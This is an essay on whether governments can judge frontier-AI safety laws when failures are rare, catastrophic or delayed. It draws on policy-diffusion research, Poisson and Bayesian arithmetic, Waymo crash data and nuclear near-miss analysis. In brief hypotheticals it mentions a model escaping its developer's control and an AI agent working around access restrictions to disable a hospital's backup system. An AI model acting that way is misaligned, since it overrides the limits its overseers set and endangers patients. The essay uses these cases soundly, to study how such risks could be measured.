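# Can governments learn which AI regulations work when failures are rare and delayed?

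## How governments are supposed to learn from each other's rules

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy affects the choices of others. Political scientists have studied it for decades among the American states and more recently among countries, because policies often spread in waves. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, note that the share of democratic countries rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000. Selling off state companies went from an odd idea in a 1979 British election manifesto to ordinary economic policy in about twenty years. A common explanation for such waves is that governments learn from each other, watching how a policy turned out elsewhere and adopting it if it turned out well.

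This explanation is a poor fit for rules against severe failures of artificial intelligence (AI). A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control. Such failures may be rare, catastrophic or slow to appear, so a government that waits to see how a rule turned out may have no results to study.

Governments have begun to legislate on AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report what the law calls "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes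 effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Since August 2026, the European Union's much broader AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Of the three state laws, only California's had taken effect by early December 2026, giving about eleven months of experience.

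### Four ways a policy spreads

A rule can spread widely without anyone checking whether it works. Simmons and colleagues sort the ways governments influence each other into four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, work out what each changes in a government's calculation.

A government learns from others when their experience changes its belief about what a policy achieves. If a ministry drops its plan to cut unemployment benefits because unemployment rose after a neighbouring country cut its own, it has learned something, even if its conclusion is wrong. A government emulates others when it adopts a policy because of who has adopted it or how accepted it is, without evidence of its results. Braun and Gilardi give an example from business, where ISO 9000 certificates for quality management spread from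 company to company although their effect on efficiency is dubious.

Competition works through the side effects of one country's policy on others. When a country lowers its corporate tax to attract investment, its rivals' higher rates bring in less money, whether or not their governments think the cut was a good idea. Coercion requires a stronger party that attaches penalties or rewards to the choice, as when the European Union links membership talks to reforms. Turkey abolished the death penalty soon after it became a candidate.

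Governments can also adopt the same law independently because they face the same problem. Ageing populations put pension reform on the agenda of most rich countries at about the same time. Braun and Gilardi call this "spurious diffusion" because it only looks like governments influencing each other.

Of these routes, only learning ties a rule's popularity to its results. Suppose ten states have adopted an AI law. If the later states adopted it because it had worked in the earlier ones, an official in an eleventh state can treat the tenth adoption as some evidence that the law works. But if they adopted it to look responsible, their decisions reflect their own motives and give the official no evidence about the law's effects.

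### The Bayesian model

The political scientist Covadonga Meseguer (2005) models governments as rational learners in *Rational Learning and Bounded Learning in the Diffusion of Policy Innovations*. In this model, governments use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a policy from its observed outcomes at home and abroad.

A government starts with a prior belief about the average result of each policy. The belief has a value, say 2 percent economic growth a year, and a firmness, which one can express as the number of real observations it is worth. Call that number τ. The government then observes n cases of the policy and takes their average result. Its new belief, the posterior mean, is a weighted average of the two:

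posterior mean = (τ × prior mean + n × observed mean) ÷ (τ + n)

The government gives the evidence a weight of n ÷ (τ + n), where n is the number of cases observed and τ is the number of observations its prior is worth, so the weight grows as cases accumulate. The posterior becomes the next year's prior, now worth τ + n observations, and the government updates it with new cases. It does this for each available policy and picks the one it expects to work best.

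Meseguer compared two trade policies, import substitution, which protects domestic industry from foreign goods, and export orientation, which does not favour the home market. For a government entering her data in 1964, she set the prior at 2.24 percent growth under import substitution and 1.97 percent under export orientation, so this government starts out slightly favouring import substitution. Across her whole sample, growth averaged 1.18 percent under import substitution and 3.13 percent under export orientation. Suppose that the prior carries as much weight as ten country-years of evidence (a country-year is one country living under one policy for one year), and that every new batch of evidence matches those sample averages.

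| Country-years observed under each policy | Believed growth, import substitution | Believed growth, export orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24% | 1.97% |
| 1 | 2.14% | 2.08% |
| 2 | 2.06% | 2.16% |
| 10 | 1.71% | 2.55% |
| 90 | 1.29% | 3.01% |

Two observations of each policy are enough to change this government's mind, but real results can vary widely under the same policy. In 1986, growth among the export-oriented countries ranged from 9.6 percent in South Korea to minus 6.01 percent in Mexico. A government that looked at only two of them could have concluded that the policy worked or that it failed, depending on which two it chose. Meseguer therefore assumes that governments track the spread of results as well as the average, and that they dislike spread. When the same policy precedes both a boom and a slump, a government can't easily tell whether the policy caused either.

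If the same government had held its protectionist belief more firmly, treating it as worth 1,000 country-years of evidence, it would still expect slightly more growth from import substitution after 90 observations of each policy (2.15 percent against 2.07). *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) illustrates the effect of firm priors with three imaginary policymakers who see the same ten data points, which strongly suggest that tax cuts raise revenue. The firm sceptic remains a sceptic, the believer's view barely changes, and the undecided policymaker leans weakly towards thinking that tax cuts raise revenue. All three reason perfectly and would end up agreeing with enough data, but ten points are too few.

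A government may change its beliefs about which policy works best without changing its policy. In Braun and Gilardi's version of the model, a government multiplies a policy's effectiveness by its payoff to the government, in votes or ideological satisfaction. Suppose the current policy scores 0.5 for effectiveness and 1 for payoff, and the alternative scores 0.7 and 0.6. The alternative works better, but its combined score is 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the current policy, so the government would keep the current policy even if reform had no cost.

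### What happened where results were visible

Meseguer tested the model on 51 developing countries between 1964 and 1990. The share with open trade regimes rose from about 20 percent at the start of the 1980s to over 60 percent at the end of the decade, the kind of shift that learning should explain. She calculated what each government should have believed, based on growth in its own country, its region and the rest of the world, and checked whether those beliefs predicted the switch to open trade.

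In the simplest version of the model, average growth under the two policies had no reliable effect on governments' decisions. Governments seem to have noticed how widely the results varied, and this put them off. Meseguer then replaced the averages with star performers, using Chile for the region and East Asia for the world. This version did predict when Latin American countries opened up, although the effect of Chile's growth was significant only at the 10 percent level. In Africa, growth in Chile and East Asia had no detectable effect.

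Meseguer concludes that governments were rational to learn from nearby successes, because gathering information takes resources. That seems generous, since a government that studies only successes ignores the many cases where the policy disappointed. From 1986 to 1990, export-oriented countries grew by 6.10 percent a year in East Asia but by only 0.60 percent in both Africa and Latin America. East Asia's faster growth may have come from open trade or from something else about the region.

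Meseguer (2006), in *Learning and economic policy choices*, finds that learning, alone or together with imposition or imitation, helps explain why governments liberalized trade, privatized companies and signed agreements with the International Monetary Fund, but not why they made their central banks independent. For regulation, which is closer to AI law, Meseguer (2005), in *Policy learning, policy diffusion, and the making of a new order*, reports only preliminary tests, in which both learning and emulation helped explain governments' choices.

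Other researchers are more skeptical. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a volume of such studies, judge that neither learning nor coercion did much to spread free markets and democracy, and that competition and emulation did more. They think rational learning requires too much information and too much inference. In one of their cases, rich countries were cutting their public workforces. Once economists had settled on the policy, evidence that cuts had helped the economy elsewhere made further cuts more likely, but evidence that cuts had not helped did not make them less likely. The two camps disagree partly because they assume governments watch different outcomes. On privatization, for instance, one study in the volume looked for effects on budget deficits. It is not obvious how anyone would determine which outcome a cabinet had in mind.

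Gilardi's study of unemployment benefits comes closest to directly observing governments learn from each other. It covers 18 rich countries and one policy, the share of a lost salary that unemployment insurance replaces. Gilardi paired every country with every other and checked, for each year, whether the first cut benefits after the second had done so. He also recorded how the second country's cut turned out, both for unemployment over the electoral term and for the vote of the party that led the government. This gave him 3,332 usable observations.

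Across all governments, neither unemployment in the other country nor the other government's election results made any difference to whether a government followed a cut. Both mattered once Gilardi separated governments by party. A government run entirely by left-wing parties was about 7 percentage points more likely to follow a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country. A government run entirely by right-wing parties showed no visible response to unemployment, but was about 4 points more likely to follow if the other government had done well in elections, so some of what governments learned from each other was how to get re-elected.

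This evidence is decent but has weaknesses. Gilardi could not measure what governments believed beforehand, so he had to use their party as a guide. When he counted only cuts of more than 0.75 points, the difference in how left and right responded to unemployment results was no longer statistically reliable. Still, later experiments with policymakers point the same way. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Butler and colleagues found that even people whose ideology favoured a policy were less willing to learn about it from the opposing party.

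### When separate choices look like learning

A more basic worry about this research is that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments that learned nothing from each other. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments choose among policies whose ideological positions they know but whose benefits they don't. They may learn about those benefits between the first period and the second, either from their own experience alone or, in the other version, from each other's experiments as well. The two versions produce similar patterns of adoption, so those patterns are often weak evidence that governments learned from each other.

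Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, tested the warning with a computer simulation. Its 49 states, arranged on a square grid, all started with the worse of two policies and had ten rounds in which to switch. When states could see perfectly how well a policy worked, the two kinds of learner were easy to tell apart. About 20 percent of the solitary learners had the better policy at the end, against more than 90 percent of those that watched their neighbours. But when Adam added some noise to what the states could see, a standard regression of each state's policy on its neighbours' policies showed a clear neighbour effect even among states programmed to ignore their neighbours.

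The two groups did differ in how often they reversed themselves. Under noise, states that learned alone went back on a switch in 4 of 4,900 cases, while most of the states that watched their neighbours did so at least once. This is one simulation with settings its author chose, and real governments are very reluctant to reverse themselves. But it suggests that a series of similar statutes in California, New York and Illinois is weak evidence of learning, and that distinguishing learning from imitation requires examining what each legislature knew.

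### What the model needs from the world

Economic growth suits Bayesian learning unusually well because statisticians publish it every year for nearly every country, so governments can see the outcome soon and often. The model also needs the observations to be independent, an assumption Meseguer Yebra (1999) states explicitly in *Learning and Economic Policy Choices with an Application to IMF Agreements*, an early draft of the same work. Finally, the outcome has to be attributable to the policy, which was already doubtful for trade.

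When harm is rare, governments learn little from each year of experience with a rule. Each jurisdiction living under the rule adds one jurisdiction-year to the record annually. But if a disaster would strike only once in several hundred jurisdiction-years without the rule, nearly all of those years will pass without one whether or not the rule works. They add to n as growth figures do, but carry far less information. In the extreme case, Meseguer notes, a government with no experience of a policy has a posterior equal to its prior, so the protectionist in the first row of the table remains a protectionist.

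When the harm is catastrophic, one jurisdiction's outcomes are not independent of another's, so they are hard to attribute to its own rules. A bad year for growth in Bolivia mostly affected Bolivia, and the next year brought another figure. A severe AI failure need not stay in the state whose law failed to prevent it, because people everywhere use the same models, so a jurisdiction with a good rule can suffer for a neighbour's bad one. The same few companies also fall under several of these laws at once. If a developer tightens its testing to satisfy New York, California's record may improve as well, and an official who treats the two states as separate experiments will count one change twice. The model also requires governments to observe the event that the rule exists to prevent.

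Delay can mislead a careful government. Suppose four jurisdictions adopt a useless rule, and the harm it fails to prevent takes ten years to appear. A government whose prior is worth ten observations, and which counts every quiet year in each jurisdiction as a good result, will have added 36 good results by the end of year nine. When the four bad results arrive in year ten, they get a weight of 4 in 50, or 8 percent. In this model, each new result changes the government's estimate less as observations accumulate, which is sensible only when early results resemble later ones.

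A government that knows about the delay can leave the early years out when it judges a rule. Meseguer similarly points out that many economic reforms bring a recession before they bring growth, so an early verdict would be wrong. But waiting also carries a risk. Meseguer Yebra notes that if the theory behind a policy predicts results in five years, a government may disregard whatever happens before then. Until the results come in, it can base its beliefs about the rule only on the ideas that led it to adopt the rule.

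## Working out how much a record without disasters can prove

Before crediting a law with an absence of disasters, an official can do a short calculation to see how strongly that absence supports the claim. It requires guessing how often disasters would happen without the rule and how often they would happen if the rule works. Suppose a jurisdiction without the rule would suffer 0.05 disasters a year on average, or one every twenty years, and a working rule would halve this to 0.025, or one every forty. Nobody knows the real rates for severe AI failures. These guesses are probably much too high for many of the failures legislators worry about, and lower rates would make every result below worse.

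### Disasters as a Poisson process

A Poisson process is the usual statistical model for events that strike at random moments. It assumes that the average rate stays constant, that events come one at a time, and that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ disasters per jurisdiction-year and the record covers T jurisdiction-years, the expected number of disasters is λT. The probability of seeing exactly k of them is

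P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For a record without disasters, k is zero and the formula shrinks to e^(−λT).

We can check this by dividing the year into days. At 0.05 disasters a year, the chance of a disaster on any given day is about 0.000137, so the chance of a day without one is 0.999863. The chance of a whole year without a disaster is 0.999863 raised to the power of 365, which is 0.951, the same as e^(−0.05).

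Two states that have each had the rule for five years without a disaster provide ten quiet jurisdiction-years. If the rule does nothing, the expected number of disasters over that period was 0.5, and the chance of seeing none was e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If the rule works, the expected number was 0.25, and the chance of seeing none was e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a likelihood ratio of e^0.25, or about 1.28, which means that ten quiet years are 1.28 times as probable if the rule works as if it does nothing.

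Under Bayes' rule, the official multiplies the prior odds that the rule works by this number. Someone who started at 50 percent should move to 56 percent. Longer quiet records do better, but slowly:

| Quiet jurisdiction-years | Chance if the rule does nothing | Chance if the rule works | Likelihood ratio | New belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 78% | 1.28 | 56% |
| 30 | 22% | 47% | 2.12 | 68% |
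| 60 | 5% | 22% | 4.48 | 82% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 5% | 20.1 | 95% |

Even a rule that works has only a 5 percent chance of going the 120 jurisdiction-years in the last row without a disaster. Such a record would persuade most people, but an official who waits for one will probably never get it.

Each disaster halves the likelihood ratio, because a working rule makes disasters half as frequent. Ten jurisdiction-years with one disaster give a ratio of 0.64, which lowers the undecided official's confidence that the rule works to 39 percent. Offsetting one disaster takes about 28 jurisdiction-years without another. But one disaster doesn't show that the rule failed, since even with a working rule, 22 percent of records of ten jurisdiction-years would include at least one.

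All of this assumes that the jurisdictions' outcomes are independent. If ten jurisdictions each went one year without a severe failure, but any such failure would have hit all ten at once, their combined record is only as informative as one jurisdiction-year, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.28 to 1.03.

### What it takes to rule something out

An official might ask a more modest question about how high the true rate could still be after T jurisdiction-years without a disaster. The usual answer is the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996 ÷ T, which statisticians round to 3 ÷ T and call the rule of three. The official can then say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ T.

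Thirty jurisdiction-years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1, which is twice the example's rate without any rule. The rule could have made disasters nearly twice as common and still be consistent with this record. Lowering the limit to 0.05 takes 60 jurisdiction-years without a disaster, and lowering it to 0.025 takes 120.

To show that the rule helps, the official would ideally compare jurisdictions that have it with jurisdictions that don't. Two conventions fix how much data this needs. A 5 percent significance level means that a useless rule has a 5 percent chance of looking different from no rule, and 80 percent power means that a real difference has an 80 percent chance of showing up. The number of jurisdiction-years needed in each group is approximately

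n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two rates. With rates of 0.05 and 0.025, n is about 940. If 25 American states had the rule and 25 did not, the comparison would take about 38 years. California, New York and Illinois on their own would need more than 300 years to supply their half of it.

Over those 940 jurisdiction-years per group, the official should expect about 47 disasters without the rule and 24 with it. Proof at this standard therefore requires around 70 disasters, and no government would continue the study through that many.

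The number of jurisdiction-years needed depends heavily on the guesses. Testing a rule that prevented nine disasters in ten, rather than half, would take only about 210 in each group. If the official somehow knew the exact disaster rate without the rule, about 400 jurisdiction-years under the rule would be enough, with no comparison group. If disasters were ten times rarer both with and without the rule, each group would need 9,400.

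### Harm that surfaces late

So far the official has seen every disaster as soon as someone caused it. But some AI failures could stay hidden for years. For example, a model might introduce a flaw into widely used software that nobody exploits until long afterwards.

Suppose that the delay between cause and visible harm follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten years. This means that a hidden harm has the same chance of surfacing each year, about 9.5 percent, however long it has already stayed hidden. Suppose also that AI systems cause harms at an even pace over the first five years of the rule. A harm from the first day has a 39 percent chance of having surfaced by the end of the fifth year, while a harm from the last day has almost none. Averaging over the whole period gives

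visible share = 1 − (10 ÷ 5) × (1 − e^(−5/10)) ≈ 0.21

About 21 percent of the harms are visible at the end of the fifth year, and 37 percent after ten years at the same steady pace.

Two states with five disaster-free years each still have ten jurisdiction-years between them, but these now count as only about two jurisdiction-years of evidence. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 1.28 to 1.05, and the undecided official's confidence should rise from 50 percent to 51 percent.

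In an older industry, delay can make a good rule look bad. Suppose the same hazard had existed for decades before the rule, and the rule halves the number of new disasters. About 88 percent of the disasters that surface in the rule's first five years will still date from before it. The visible total will therefore fall by only about 11 percent, and an impatient legislature could repeal the rule. Frontier AI doesn't yet have much of a backlog of disasters that have yet to surface, but it will by the time most governments legislate.

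Officials could correct for the delay before failures appear if they knew how long it typically was, but nobody knows this for severe AI failures, because almost none have developed from start to finish.

### Models that change faster than the record grows

The Poisson model also assumes that disasters occur at a constant rate, which is hard to defend for AI. Developers release new AI models every few months. These can do things that earlier models could not, and people use them in new ways, so a year without disasters from last year's models is weak evidence about next year's.

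One remedy is to discount old evidence. Suppose that a year-old observation counts for half as much as a fresh one, a two-year-old observation for a quarter, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, each jurisdiction could contribute no more than two years' worth of evidence, and ten jurisdictions no more than 20, however long they waited. Without any disasters, the likelihood ratio would level off at e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the undecided official would never get past 62 percent confidence.

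The factor of one half is only a guess. A gentler discount raises the ceiling, but any fixed yearly discount still imposes one. Delay makes the problem worse, because slow harms are a reason to wait ten years before judging a rule, and by then the models that caused them will be long out of use.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

An official may also worry about failures unlike any on record. Here the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data.

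Imagine a file of incident reports, sorted by type. Statisticians call the probability that the next report will be of a type not yet in the file the "missing mass". The Good–Turing estimator sets it equal to the share of reports whose type appears exactly once, so if 12 reports out of 100 are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 12 percent. The estimator works well when the probabilities of rarer and rarer types decrease slowly, which statisticians call a heavy tail, but it fails when they decrease fast, as when each type is half as likely as the one before.

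*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every possible distribution when estimating the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes not yet observed. Relative error matters here because an official wants to know whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million, and both are close to zero in absolute terms.

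They illustrate this with two possible worlds, in each of which an official has 1,000 observations. In one world, each observation has a one in a million chance of being anything other than a single ordinary outcome. In the other, that chance is one in 100 million. All 1,000 observations will almost certainly be ordinary in both worlds, so the official will have the same record and must give the same estimate. Because the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100, that estimate will be wrong by a factor of ten or more in at least one of the worlds.

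One might hope that a longer record would settle the matter, since the two worlds would eventually look different. The main proof removes that hope by constructing a single distribution on which a given estimator keeps failing as the data grow:

1. Start with outcomes that are each half as likely as the one before. Split every outcome after the first into a pair, giving a quarter of its probability to one member and three quarters to the other. Which member gets the larger share is a free choice for each pair.
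2. Take two versions that make opposite choices for one pair. With a small but fixed probability, a sample of the right size contains every outcome up to the first member of that pair and nothing beyond it.
3. The same sample can come from either version, but the missing mass is 7/5 as large in one as in the other. The estimator gives one answer for both, so it must be off for at least one of them. Keep the version on which it fails.
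4. Move to the next pair, double the sample size and repeat without end.

The proof guarantees only a tiny error, so it doesn't show that estimates of unseen risks are wildly wrong in practice. Mossel and Ohannessian show only that the estimate has a more than 1 in 10,000 chance of being off by more than one part in 10,000, and they say they made little effort to improve these numbers. The theorem does show that anyone who puts a number on an unseen risk is relying on an assumption about how rare events behave that the data alone can't supply. With a suitable assumption, estimation becomes possible. Good–Turing succeeds if the tail is heavy, and a simple formula works if the official knows that the distribution is geometric, meaning that each outcome is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before.

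Similarly, no method can reliably estimate the chance that the next disaster will cause a larger loss than any so far. The rule of three avoids this problem because it gives only an upper limit. After 30 jurisdiction-years without a disaster, the true rate might be just under 0.1 per jurisdiction-year or a thousand times lower.

Human extinction is a special case because nobody would survive to record it. Officials who check the record will find no extinctions, whether the risk each year was one in a million or one in ten. Survivors are certain to see this under both a good rule and a useless one, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

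### How people read a quiet record

An official who goes by experience instead of these calculations will tend to give too little weight to rare disasters. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, review experiments in which people choose repeatedly and see the results. People in these experiments usually behave as if rare events were less likely than they are.

In one experiment, participants chose 25 times between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble with a 1 percent chance of paying 101 and a 99 percent chance of paying 1. Both options had the same average payoff, and the experimenters told participants the odds. In the first five rounds, before participants saw any results, they took the gamble 55 percent of the time. Once they began to see results, this fell to 41 percent, even though they already knew the odds.

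Erev and Marx attribute this to people's reliance on small samples. People act as if they recalled a few similar past occasions and chose whatever had worked best in them, and a sample that small usually contains no rare event. In the running example, an official who thinks back over ten jurisdiction-years without a rule will find no disaster 61 percent of the time, and could then easily conclude that there is no problem for a rule to solve.

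People give a rare event too much weight when they read about it instead of going through a period in which it doesn't happen. In a classic study that Erev and Marx cite, 83 percent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. Listing possibilities can have a similar effect. When people estimated the probability that a faulty fuel system was keeping a car from starting, their average answer was 15 percent, but it rose to 23 percent when they saw a list of possible fuel system faults.

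A legislature that has just heard detailed testimony about engineered pandemics may therefore overrate the danger. After five years without a disaster, it may underrate the danger, although a record that short should barely change anyone's estimate. I am extrapolating from experiments that mostly involved individuals making quick choices for small stakes, whereas officials have advisers and time to think. I am more confident that officials would err in the same directions than that their errors would be as large.

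Companies under the rule learn from experience too. Erev and Marx describe a study of university exams in which cheating fell when proctors put off drawing up seating maps, which could have supported harsh punishments, and concentrated on moving students to the front row if they looked around. If companies respond the same way, a huge fine that regulators almost never impose may deter less than its size suggests.

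### What self-driving cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars have the best public safety statistics of any AI system, and they show how the same record can be long enough to judge one outcome but too short to judge another. Kalra and Paddock made the classic calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

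Showing an improvement would take much more driving. If the cars had 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that regulators should plan to revise their rules as evidence came in.

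Ten years later, the company that grew out of Google's project has almost reached the 275 million. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. It got there by carrying passengers, so the public was using the cars while the evidence accumulated. The frequent outcomes now give a clear answer:

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
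|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where the Waymo cars drive most. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes in the most severe category over this distance. Waymo had about three, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

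These are the company's own figures, but an independent check agrees with them fairly well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

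Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2025. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would, by luck, have one death or none about 20 percent of the time.

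The record also includes a death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider later died in hospital. The human death rate covers all deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the rule of three no longer applies, and the distance needed to show a rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles rises from about 272 million miles to about 430 million.

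Deciding what counts is even harder in cases like one in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. When a record contains so few deaths, including or excluding one can change the conclusion.

The human benchmark is changing too. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the death rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99 per 100 million miles. This national average also includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparisons cover city streets, so the correct benchmark for deaths is uncertain.

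The cars have also changed over time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's observation that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a statistical test. Pooling is common practice in vehicle safety research, and recent versions account for most of the miles, since by Understanding AI's figures the company had driven only 127 million by September 2025. Still, the pooled rate is an average over versions, some of which are no longer on the road. An official who wants to know about the current software has to either rely on that average or use the small record of the current version alone.

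Raw crash counts would have been of little use to the official. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 US crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Most were rear-end collisions, sideswipes and backing accidents, and the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 percent of the crashes that occurred with the system engaged. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged only 22 percent serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police.

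Interpreting a crash count also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. US companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Among the driverless operators, only Waymo publishes the distance its cars drive without a human driver, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of the others. Reports of AI incidents will have the same gap unless developers also disclose how much people use their models.

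## Choosing near misses to count in place of disasters

Comparing jurisdictions with and without the rule would take around 70 disasters. An official could collect that many events much sooner by counting near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but caused far less or none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 percent did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

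Suppose AI near misses were 300 times as common as disasters and a working rule halved both. A jurisdiction without the rule would then have 15 near misses a year to count instead of 0.05 disasters, and one with the rule would have 7.5. The comparison would need only about 3 jurisdiction-years in each group, compared with 940 when counting disasters. California, New York and Illinois could supply their half of the data in about a year instead of more than 300.

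Counting near misses in place of disasters works only if the rule reduces both by the same proportion. The usual reason to expect this is the common-cause assumption that near misses and disasters have the same causes, so reducing one reduces the other. The near misses also have to be independent. If one flaw in one model causes 1,000 near misses at 1,000 companies, officials have learned about only one flaw. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count such repeats as an unsolved problem. Companies also have to report the same share of near misses with the rule as without it, which is unlikely if the rule itself requires reports.

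### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the path to an accident into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, such as an AI agent's tendency to work around access restrictions. It becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world, such as when a hospital connects the agent to its network. If the agent then disables the hospital's backup system and a technician restores it before anyone needs it, the hospital has had a near miss. If the main system fails before the backup is restored and patients suffer, the hospital has had a harm event.

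The official has to choose which stage to count. Hazards are plentiful, but most never lead to harm. Events closer to disaster are better evidence about disasters, but they are rarer.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio was running at 9 percent power when a false signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The operators took about 25 minutes to realize this and close a backup valve, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) event sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*.

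In the meantime, the operators had wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that they had apparently relied on the rising water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The incident had no serious consequences.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A control room light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They too worried about a high water level in the pressurizer and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. This time the leak lasted more than two hours, and the reactor core was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if the operators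 had not cut the flow.

More than a year earlier, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also pointed out the danger. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC warned the companies that ran the reactors.

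### Estimating how close each event came

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. In 1978, before the accident, a review group had recommended that the agency analyse real events using methods from an earlier theoretical study of reactor risk, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event on a known path to a disaster, which for the NRC means severe damage to a reactor's core. Each precursor is weighted by the chance that the disaster would have followed.

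Analysts start from the reports that plants file about malfunctions. They take the event as given, mark the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of the plant, and calculate the probability that every remaining barrier would have failed too. For a single path to core damage, the formula is

conditional probability of core damage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability that one remaining barrier fails, given that the barriers before it have failed.

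Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Its backup generators fail with probability 0.01. If they do, a steam-driven cooling pump fails with probability 0.05, and if the pump fails too, the crew fails to restore power in time with probability 0.2. The probability of all three failures is the product of these numbers, 0.0001. If the generators were in poor repair and had a 0.1 probability of failing, it would be 0.001.

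When a safety system is out of order for weeks but nothing happens that would require it, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that time.

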